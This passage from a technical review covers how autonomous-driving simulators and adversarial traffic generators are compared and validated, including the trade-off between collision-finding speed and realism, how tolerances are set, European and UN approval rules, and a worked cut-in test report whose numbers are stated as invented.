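On nuScenes, CCFM finds collisions almost twice as fast but is less realistic. On nuPlan, it finds them 1.5 times as fast at the same realism distance, so whether there is a trade-off between speed and realism depends on the dataset. Longer simulations raise the collision rate but are inefficient. Extending the nuScenes runs to 20 seconds raised CCFM's rate to 59.9 per cent, but each collision then took 528 seconds of computing.

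In a separate comparison, nudging produced fewer collisions and less realistic traffic than the hard condition. The basic traffic model had a collision rate of 8.2 per cent and a realism distance of 0.77. Adding a nudge raised these to 10.2 per cent and 0.92, while adding the hard condition raised them to 46.4 per cent and 0.78. However, the comparison tests only one version of nudging, and SAFE-SIM itself has a collision rate much higher than 10.2 per cent.

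The realism distance here covers the whole scene, so one unrealistic adversary among many ordinary cars hardly affects it. In the nuScenes test, CCFM's adversary was on average 12.0 metres from its recorded path, compared with 8.1 metres for SAFE-SIM's. Li and colleagues also say they don't separate avoidable from unavoidable collisions, so part of CCFM's lead could come from unavoidable crashes like those that gave Adv-BMT its low solution rate.

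Basing the adversary on real crashes involves a more ordinary trade-off. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang et al., 2025) changes how two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, choose among 32 candidate paths. It keeps the six paths that come closest to the ego vehicle, then picks the one most similar to known unsafe driving. A neural network measures the similarity, after extra training on 144 crashes filmed by surveillance cameras.

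With this change to SEAL, the ego vehicle completed 39.1 per cent of its drives instead of 33.2, so finding a failed drive took 1.64 attempts on average instead of 1.50. The acceleration distance improved, falling from 0.160 to 0.117. CAT's average number of attempts rose by a similar amount, from 1.47 to 1.64, but its acceleration distance fell only from 0.291 to 0.281.

The slower search still produced better training scenarios, so maximising the number of collisions found per hour is the wrong goal for a generator used in training. In the comparison with SEAL, driving software trained on the crash-grounded scenarios completed 42.8 per cent of drives on average, while software trained on SEAL's own scenarios completed 39.8 per cent. In the comparison with CAT, the figures were 40.4 and 36.8 per cent. Results varied by several percentage points between training runs, but the average for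 the crash-grounded scenarios was at least as high in all seven test settings.

### Why these results don't belong in one table

Listing all these generators by collision rate would be a mistake, as the published rates for those that appear in two of the studies show.

| Generator | Recordings | One test | Another test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | Waymo | Liu and colleagues: 47.0% | Nie and colleagues: 94.9% |
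| SAFE-SIM | nuPlan | Li and colleagues: 42.1% | Cui and colleagues: 74.9% |
| CCDiff | nuScenes | Li and colleagues: 4.0% | Jing and colleagues: 12.3% |
| Adv-BMT | Waymo | Cui and colleagues: 91.5% | Liu and colleagues: 100% |

CAT's rate is twice as high in one study as in another, although both use Waymo recordings. That difference is larger than most differences between generators within a single study. The tests vary in which scenes they include, how long they run, how many attempts they allow per scene and what drives the ego vehicle. For example, CCFM's collision rate on nuScenes was 51.6 per cent when the Intelligent Driver Model drove the ego vehicle and 36.1 per cent with PDM, a planner that checks for collisions before it moves.

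Realism figures are even harder to combine. SaFeR uses Jensen-Shannon comparisons of the adversary alone, CCFM uses Wasserstein distances over the whole scene, and CounterScene uses path errors in metres. The same measure can also give different results for one generator. Adv-BMT's speed divergence is 0.142 in its own paper and 0.251 in the SaFeR paper, so it would look more realistic than SaFeR (0.161) by the first figure and much less realistic by the second. Wang and colleagues copied most of their comparison figures from earlier papers and warn against treating them as a strict ranking.

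Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, and the shape of a curve is more reliable still, because the scenes, planner and measures stay the same while one setting changes.

### Plotting the trade-off and choosing a setting

A developer therefore has to measure the trade-off with their own generator and driving software. The following procedure gives a curve good enough to base decisions on.

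1. Fix the starting scenes, the length of the simulation and the number of tries per scene before looking at any results. About 1,000 scenes give a margin of error of 2 to 3 percentage points on a collision rate like SaFeR's 0.761. With 100 scenes, CounterScene's 22.7 per cent has a margin of about 8.
2. Run the generator at five or more settings, including one with no realism limit and one with no adversary at all. The last gives the collision rate of the ordinary traffic, which was already 8.2 per cent for CCFM's basic model. If the rate jumps between two neighbouring settings, add more between them.
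3. Use the driving software under test to control the ego vehicle, since a recorded path can give a curve of the wrong shape.
4. For each collision, save the adversary's path and replay it against one or more strong planners. If any of them gets through without a collision, count the collision as avoidable. This links the two outcomes scenario by scenario, so there is no need to multiply separate rates.
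5. Measure the realism of the adversary alone, with at least one measure that the generator doesn't use in training or selection. Report impossible accelerations, road departures and collisions with third vehicles separately.
6. Divide the total computing time, including retries and rejected scenarios, by the number of avoidable collisions. Plot this against the realism distance.

The target for the realism distance should be above zero, because an adversary that matches the recorded vehicle exactly adds no new behavior, and a driver who is about to cause a crash doesn't drive like an average one. Recorded near-misses are a better reference than average driving where there are enough of them. The distance between two halves of those recordings shows how small a distance is worth aiming for. If that distance were 0.15 for SaFeR's speed divergence, for example, there would be no reason to go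 from 20 actions to 10.

A setting can be ruled out if another is both faster and more realistic. On the rough products above, SaFeR's settings of 50 and 100 are slower and less realistic than 20, though the difference in speed is too small to be certain. Among the remaining settings, it is better to decide on the largest acceptable realism distance first and then choose the fastest setting within it. Adding speed and realism into one score brings back the problem of the penalty weight, where a small change in the weight can move the choice from one extreme to the other.

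The acceptable distance from recorded driving depends on what the scenarios are for. A team looking for faults can start with a loose setting and have engineers review the avoidable collisions. Training needs a stricter setting because the software will adapt to the traffic it trains on. The team should also repeat the measurements after each major software update. As the software improves, it will avoid collisions in more of the mild scenarios, so the team will stop finding dangerous scenarios at the strict settings first.

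## Deciding whether a simulator is realistic enough for its purpose

A developer cannot decide whether a simulator is good enough solely from a score of how closely its traffic matches recorded traffic, because errors of the same size can have very different consequences.

Suppose 4 per cent of real cut-ins are tight, meaning that the ego vehicle is closing in with a headway of less than half a second. One simulator produces ordinary cut-ins in place of all the tight ones. Another produces the right share of tight cut-ins but gives 4 per cent of all cut-ins a headway of 3 seconds instead of 2. Both differ from the recordings by 0.04 in total variation distance. In a test of how often the ego vehicle brakes hard, the first error would remove most of the hard braking, while the second would hardly affect the result.

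The consequences also depend on the software under test, since a cautious planner may easily handle gaps that make another planner brake hard. Rahmani and colleagues point out that different purposes may need different measures. The pass mark must therefore be based on the decision the simulation will support.

### From a decision to a tolerance

The decision should be specific enough to settle by testing. For example, "Does the new software brake harder than 3 metres per second squared in fewer than 5 per cent of cut-ins on motorways with a 100 km/h limit?" is a better question than "Is the new software safe around cut-ins?", which is too vague.

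The next step is to find out which traffic errors would change the answer. Suppose a pilot run shows that the software brakes hard in 50 per cent of tight cut-ins and 1 per cent of the others. If 4 per cent of cut-ins are tight, the overall rate is

0.04 × 0.50 + 0.96 × 0.01 ≈ 0.030

or 3.0 per cent. The rate would reach the 5 per cent limit if 8.2 per cent of cut-ins were tight. An error of about 4 percentage points in the share of tight cut-ins would therefore reverse the decision, while errors among comfortable gaps would change little. The developer can test other properties by varying them one at a time, such as how long a lane change takes or whether the other driver brakes afterwards. Sim agents with adjustable styles, like the cautious and aggressive ones in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, are useful for this. If the answer is the same at both extremes, that aspect of the traffic doesn't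 need to be very accurate.

The tolerance should be well below the error that would reverse the decision, because several small errors can add up. Here it could be 2 percentage points. It also has to be larger than the real-to-real baseline, or even a perfect simulator could fail. The developer should write the tolerance down before comparing the simulator with new recordings, since it's tempting to widen it after the simulator fails.

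Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) give a good example of setting a margin in *Quantifying Fidelity*, although their subject is synthetic camera images. They wanted to adjust the images without making a driving system's outputs on them less similar to its outputs on real images. In pilot experiments, they deliberately reduced this similarity until a simple lane-keeping check got visibly worse, then set the margin below that point.

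Another of their thresholds is less useful as a pass mark because it is set at the distance below which 90 or 95 per cent of the synthetic images in a calibration set fall. That share of the set therefore passes however poor the images are. They also suggest setting the threshold from distances between matched real images, which would avoid this problem.

The last step is to check the simulator against recordings not used to build or adjust it. Suppose 4.5 per cent of 1,000 new recorded cut-ins are tight, compared with 4.0 per cent of 10,000 simulated ones. The difference is 0.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 1.8 if the cut-ins are independent. The whole interval is within the tolerance of 2 points, so the simulator passes. With only 400 recorded cut-ins, the same difference would have an interval from −1.6 to 2.6, and the simulator would fail for lack of evidence.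 The developer would then need to collect more recordings rather than widen the tolerance.

### The same planners in different traffic

A developer choosing between two planners needs the simulator to rank them correctly, even if both scores are somewhat wrong. Changing the sim agents can reverse the ranking. *nuPlan-R* compared PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, with PlanTF, which learned by imitating recorded driving. These are their scores on nuPlan's hard test set.

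| Planner | Among IDM agents | Among learned agents |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| PlanTF | 60.34 | 73.41 |

PDM-Closed leads PlanTF by 15 points in one kind of traffic and trails it by 6 in the other. It would be premature to conclude that PlanTF is better on real roads. Hagedorn and colleagues found that imitation-trained planners did worse among learned SMART agents than among IDM agents, though they used the standard test set.

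The scoring rules may also contribute to the reversal. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) finds that some rules reward a planner for staying close to the recorded human drive, which disadvantages planners that don't imitate humans. The bias exists even among IDM agents. It should matter more in reactive traffic, where the recorded drive is harder to follow. Rescoring the same runs without those rules would show how much of the reversal comes from the traffic.

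Other rankings are more stable. In *CaRL* (2025), PDM-Closed scored above 92 under both log replay and IDM traffic. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, was the best learned planner in both, scoring 91.3 under replay and 90.6 under IDM traffic. The imitation-trained planners did reasonably well under replay but had difficulty with the reactive IDM traffic.

In the *AETHER* tests, Li and colleagues found that four planners ranked in the same order under log replay and in their own reactive traffic, though the differences between neighbours in the ranking were too small to be sure of the order. Collisions that were the planner's fault rose from 113 to 139 in 656 episodes, which could be chance. But when they replaced their traffic with a few IDM cars, about half the episodes had a different outcome and the scores rose. This also thinned the traffic, so it doesn't isolate the effect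 of the driving rule.

*Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) tests sim agents by running a fixed set of planners among them and checking whether the planners' scores and ranking match a reference. This is closer to what a developer needs than a path error, but the reference can be another sim agent, and agreement between two simulators doesn't show that either matches real driving. A company with driving records for several past software versions could use those records as the reference instead. If version 5 braked hard half as often as version 4 on real roads, a good simulator should show about the same improvement.

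### Michigan's track tests

Liu and colleagues followed their 2026 simulations with tests at the physical Mcity track, using two cars. A Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 encountered a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Low robotic platforms moved the dummies, and the Tesla relied on its own sensors. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five in each scenario.

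These tests show that outsiders can run the procedure on a commercial car without access to its software. They don't show whether the simulator predicts track results, because the simulated tests used Autoware, not the Tesla's software. Autoware collided in 56 per cent of the simulated left-turn cases and more often in those with the pedestrian. The Tesla's ten passes on the track could differ from those results simply because it is a different driving system. Five passes are also weak evidence about the Tesla. If the cases were a random sample, a system that failed 45 per cent of the time would pass five in a row about once in 20 attempts.

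The second car, a Lincoln running Autoware, comes closer to a paired test. It drove the same route as in simulation, surrounded by virtual vehicles, and the team gave it their exact positions instead of using its sensors. Liu and colleagues say that it had a variety of crashes, consistent with the simulation. In the one they describe, a virtual car ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. They don't give the number of laps or a crash rate for the track, so readers can't compare the track and simulation results numerically.

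The Lincoln's laps show that Autoware still crashes when it controls a real car. But the traffic was simulated on the track too, so any unrealistic behaviour would have been present in both tests. Neither car's tests validate the simulated drivers or the estimated crash rate. Liu and colleagues say they aimed to demonstrate feasibility.

### Human drivers in CARLA

Recordings contain few dangerous situations, so researchers sometimes put people in a driving simulator to see how they react. That works only if people drive there as they do on the road. In *Mind the Gap*, Rebling, Alphan and Nenninger (2026) rebuilt lane changes, cut-ins and curves from the exiD motorway recordings in CARLA and compared the driving of 25 participants with that of the recorded drivers.

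When another car cut in, the participants braked realistically in 89 per cent of cases. Simple lane changes also resembled the recordings. Participants did worse on manoeuvres that required planning. They started these 27 frames too early on average and did not carry them out at all in 26 per cent of cases. Rebling and colleagues mainly blame the simulator's narrow field of view and its lack of a rear view.

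Two of the supporting statistics are weaker evidence of realism than they appear. The study measures the similarity of lane changes with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to align two paths, so a simulated lane change can score as similar even if it happens too early or too slowly. For cut-ins, the study reports a silhouette score of 0.62 for time to collision. This score measures how clearly data separate into groups, which doesn't by itself show that simulated and recorded drivers belong to the same groups.

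The study tests people in a simulator, not simulated agents. Its results support using this set-up to collect braking reactions to cut-ins, but not to study when drivers choose to change lanes. A traffic model fitted to those lane-change decisions would reproduce the effects of the simulator's missing mirror.

### Relying on the same evidence in real and synthetic images

Safaei and colleagues' Decisive Feature Fidelity measures whether a driving system relies on the same evidence in simulation as in reality. It concerns sensor input, not traffic behaviour, so a simulator could get a perfect result even if every simulated driver cut in one metre ahead of the ego vehicle.

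The method starts with a real image and a synthetic copy of the same scene. For each image, a program searches for the smallest set of pixels it must replace to change the driving system's output. It repeats the search from several random starting points and averages the results into a map of the areas that determine the output. The distance between the two maps is their mean squared difference over a 16-by-16 grid. If the system steers left because of the road edge in one image and a shadow in the other, the maps will differ even though the outputs match.

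Safaei and colleagues applied this to 2,126 image pairs, each matching a real driving image from KITTI with its synthetic counterpart from Virtual KITTI 2. They tested three networks, which predict the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. In a single pair, adjusting the synthetic image to make the drivable-area outputs agree cut the output error by 74 per cent but increased the distance between the maps by 16 per cent. On held-out images, the correlation between output agreement and map distance was weak for all three networks, between −0.21 and 0.13.

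The weak correlation fits the claim that the measure adds information, but noise in the maps would also produce it. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026), a follow-up, describes the explanation method as noisy and sensitive to its settings, and treats the maps as a diagnostic rather than proof of what caused the output. *C-DFF* (2026) uses the same number of pairs but compares the evidence by shared concepts instead of raw pixels, to help developers find what is wrong with the images. These methods are useful for a system that drives from camera images, but don't apply to a planner that receives exact positions, as Autoware did in Michigan.

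### European and United Nations rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles for three uses: transport within a fixed area, transport along a fixed route, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers may use simulation as evidence, but not as the only evidence. The approval authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including track tests of cut-ins if cut-ins can occur where the vehicle will operate. The cut-ins must vary in distance, speed and time to collision, and some must be so tight that a collision is unavoidable.

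For the simulation itself, the manufacturer must:

- describe what the tools are for, along with their assumptions and limitations;
- justify the tolerance for differences between simulation and reality, given the purpose of the test;
- choose the measures and thresholds during the initial analysis, then show that the simulation meets them;
- estimate the uncertainty in the results and add safety margins where necessary;
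- keep a "simulation handbook" that links the results to the software version that produced them.

These rules set no numerical threshold for realism. They mention interaction between road users only as one example of what a manufacturer may validate, so two companies could hold their simulated traffic to very different standards. Leaving the tolerance open is sensible because the right tolerance depends on the decision being made. However, letting manufacturers set their own tolerances without showing them to the authority before validation is a weakness. An authority could ask for a dated record of those tolerances.

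*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left the simulation requirements unchanged. It makes possible unlimited production of vehicles with automated valet parking, which the earlier scheme limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each vehicle type.

The United Nations rules consist of a global technical regulation, which countries can write into their own law, and UN Regulation No. 185, which falls under an agreement between countries to recognize each other's vehicle approvals. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) expected them to take effect about a month later. However, countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185 from the formal notification, which is dated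 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026 and, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object, will take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

Under the UN rules, manufacturers must show that their virtual test tools are credible. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the draft global regulation relies on audited safety management rather than explicit performance figures. London, in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, adds that the draft sets no required fidelity level or accuracy threshold, though manufacturers must explain differences between simulated and real results. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and benefits from such rules. A June amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added a requirement to document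 the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools.

### A worked report for one cut-in test

This example continues the hard-braking decision from above. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release the new software only if it brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared in fewer than 5 per cent of cut-ins |
| Conditions | Motorways with a 100 km/h limit, in dry weather and daylight, with cars cutting in |
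| Reference data | 1,000 cut-ins from 40 drone recordings at two sites, all made after the last change to the simulator |
| Simulation | 10,000 cut-ins in closed-loop simulation, at the same traffic density as the recordings, with software versions and random seeds on file |
| Result | Hard braking in 3.0 per cent of cut-ins, with a sampling error of 0.3 percentage points either way |

The developer set the tolerances before seeing the new recordings. Each distance below compares two samples of 500 cut-ins.

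| Feature | Measure | Real to real | Simulated to real | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headway after the cut-in | Wasserstein | 0.07 s | 0.10 s | 0.15 s |
| Closing speed | Wasserstein | 0.3 m/s | 0.4 m/s | 0.8 m/s |
| Headway and closing speed together | Total variation, 12 cells | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Duration of the lane change | Wasserstein | 0.1 s | 0.9 s | 0.5 s |

Simulated lane changes take 4.1 seconds on average, compared with 5.0 in the recordings, so the simulator fails on this measure. The report records the failure and leaves the tolerance unchanged. To see whether the error affects the decision, the developer slowed the simulated lane changes to match the recordings and ran the test again. Hard braking fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent, so the error makes the test slightly too strict and can't explain the pass.

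The main uncertainty is the share of tight cut-ins, which is 4.0 per cent in simulation and 4.5 per cent in the recordings. Cut-ins in the same recording may resemble each other, so the developer resampled whole recordings to calculate an interval for the difference. The interval runs from −0.9 to 1.9 percentage points, so the true share could be as high as 5.9 per cent. Hard braking would then occur in 3.9 per cent of cut-ins, or about 4.2 per cent after adding sampling error, still below the limit.

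The rare-event check is inconclusive. None of the 1,000 recorded cut-ins has a time to collision below 1 second, but a true share of up to 0.3 per cent could still produce none in a sample that size. The simulation's share, 12 in 10,000 or 0.12 per cent, is within that range, so the recordings can't confirm it or rule it out. The developer also ran 200 cut-ins that required braking as hard as the hardest 1 per cent in the recordings. Three ended in a collision, and engineers examined those as possible faults but didn't count them towards any rate.

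A track test repeated 30 of the simulated cut-ins with a dummy car on a robotic platform. In 28 cases, the simulation and track results agreed on whether the software braked harder than 3 metres per second squared. In one of the other two, it braked that hard only in simulation, and in the other only on the track. This comparison checks the simulated sensors and brakes, but not how often real drivers cut in like this.

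The report accepts the simulator for this one decision. That acceptance doesn't cover crash rates, rain, darkness, or lorries and motorcycles cutting in. The developer must repeat the comparison with recordings after any change to the simulated drivers. A new version of the driving software requires another pilot run, because it may react to features of the traffic that didn't affect the old version.
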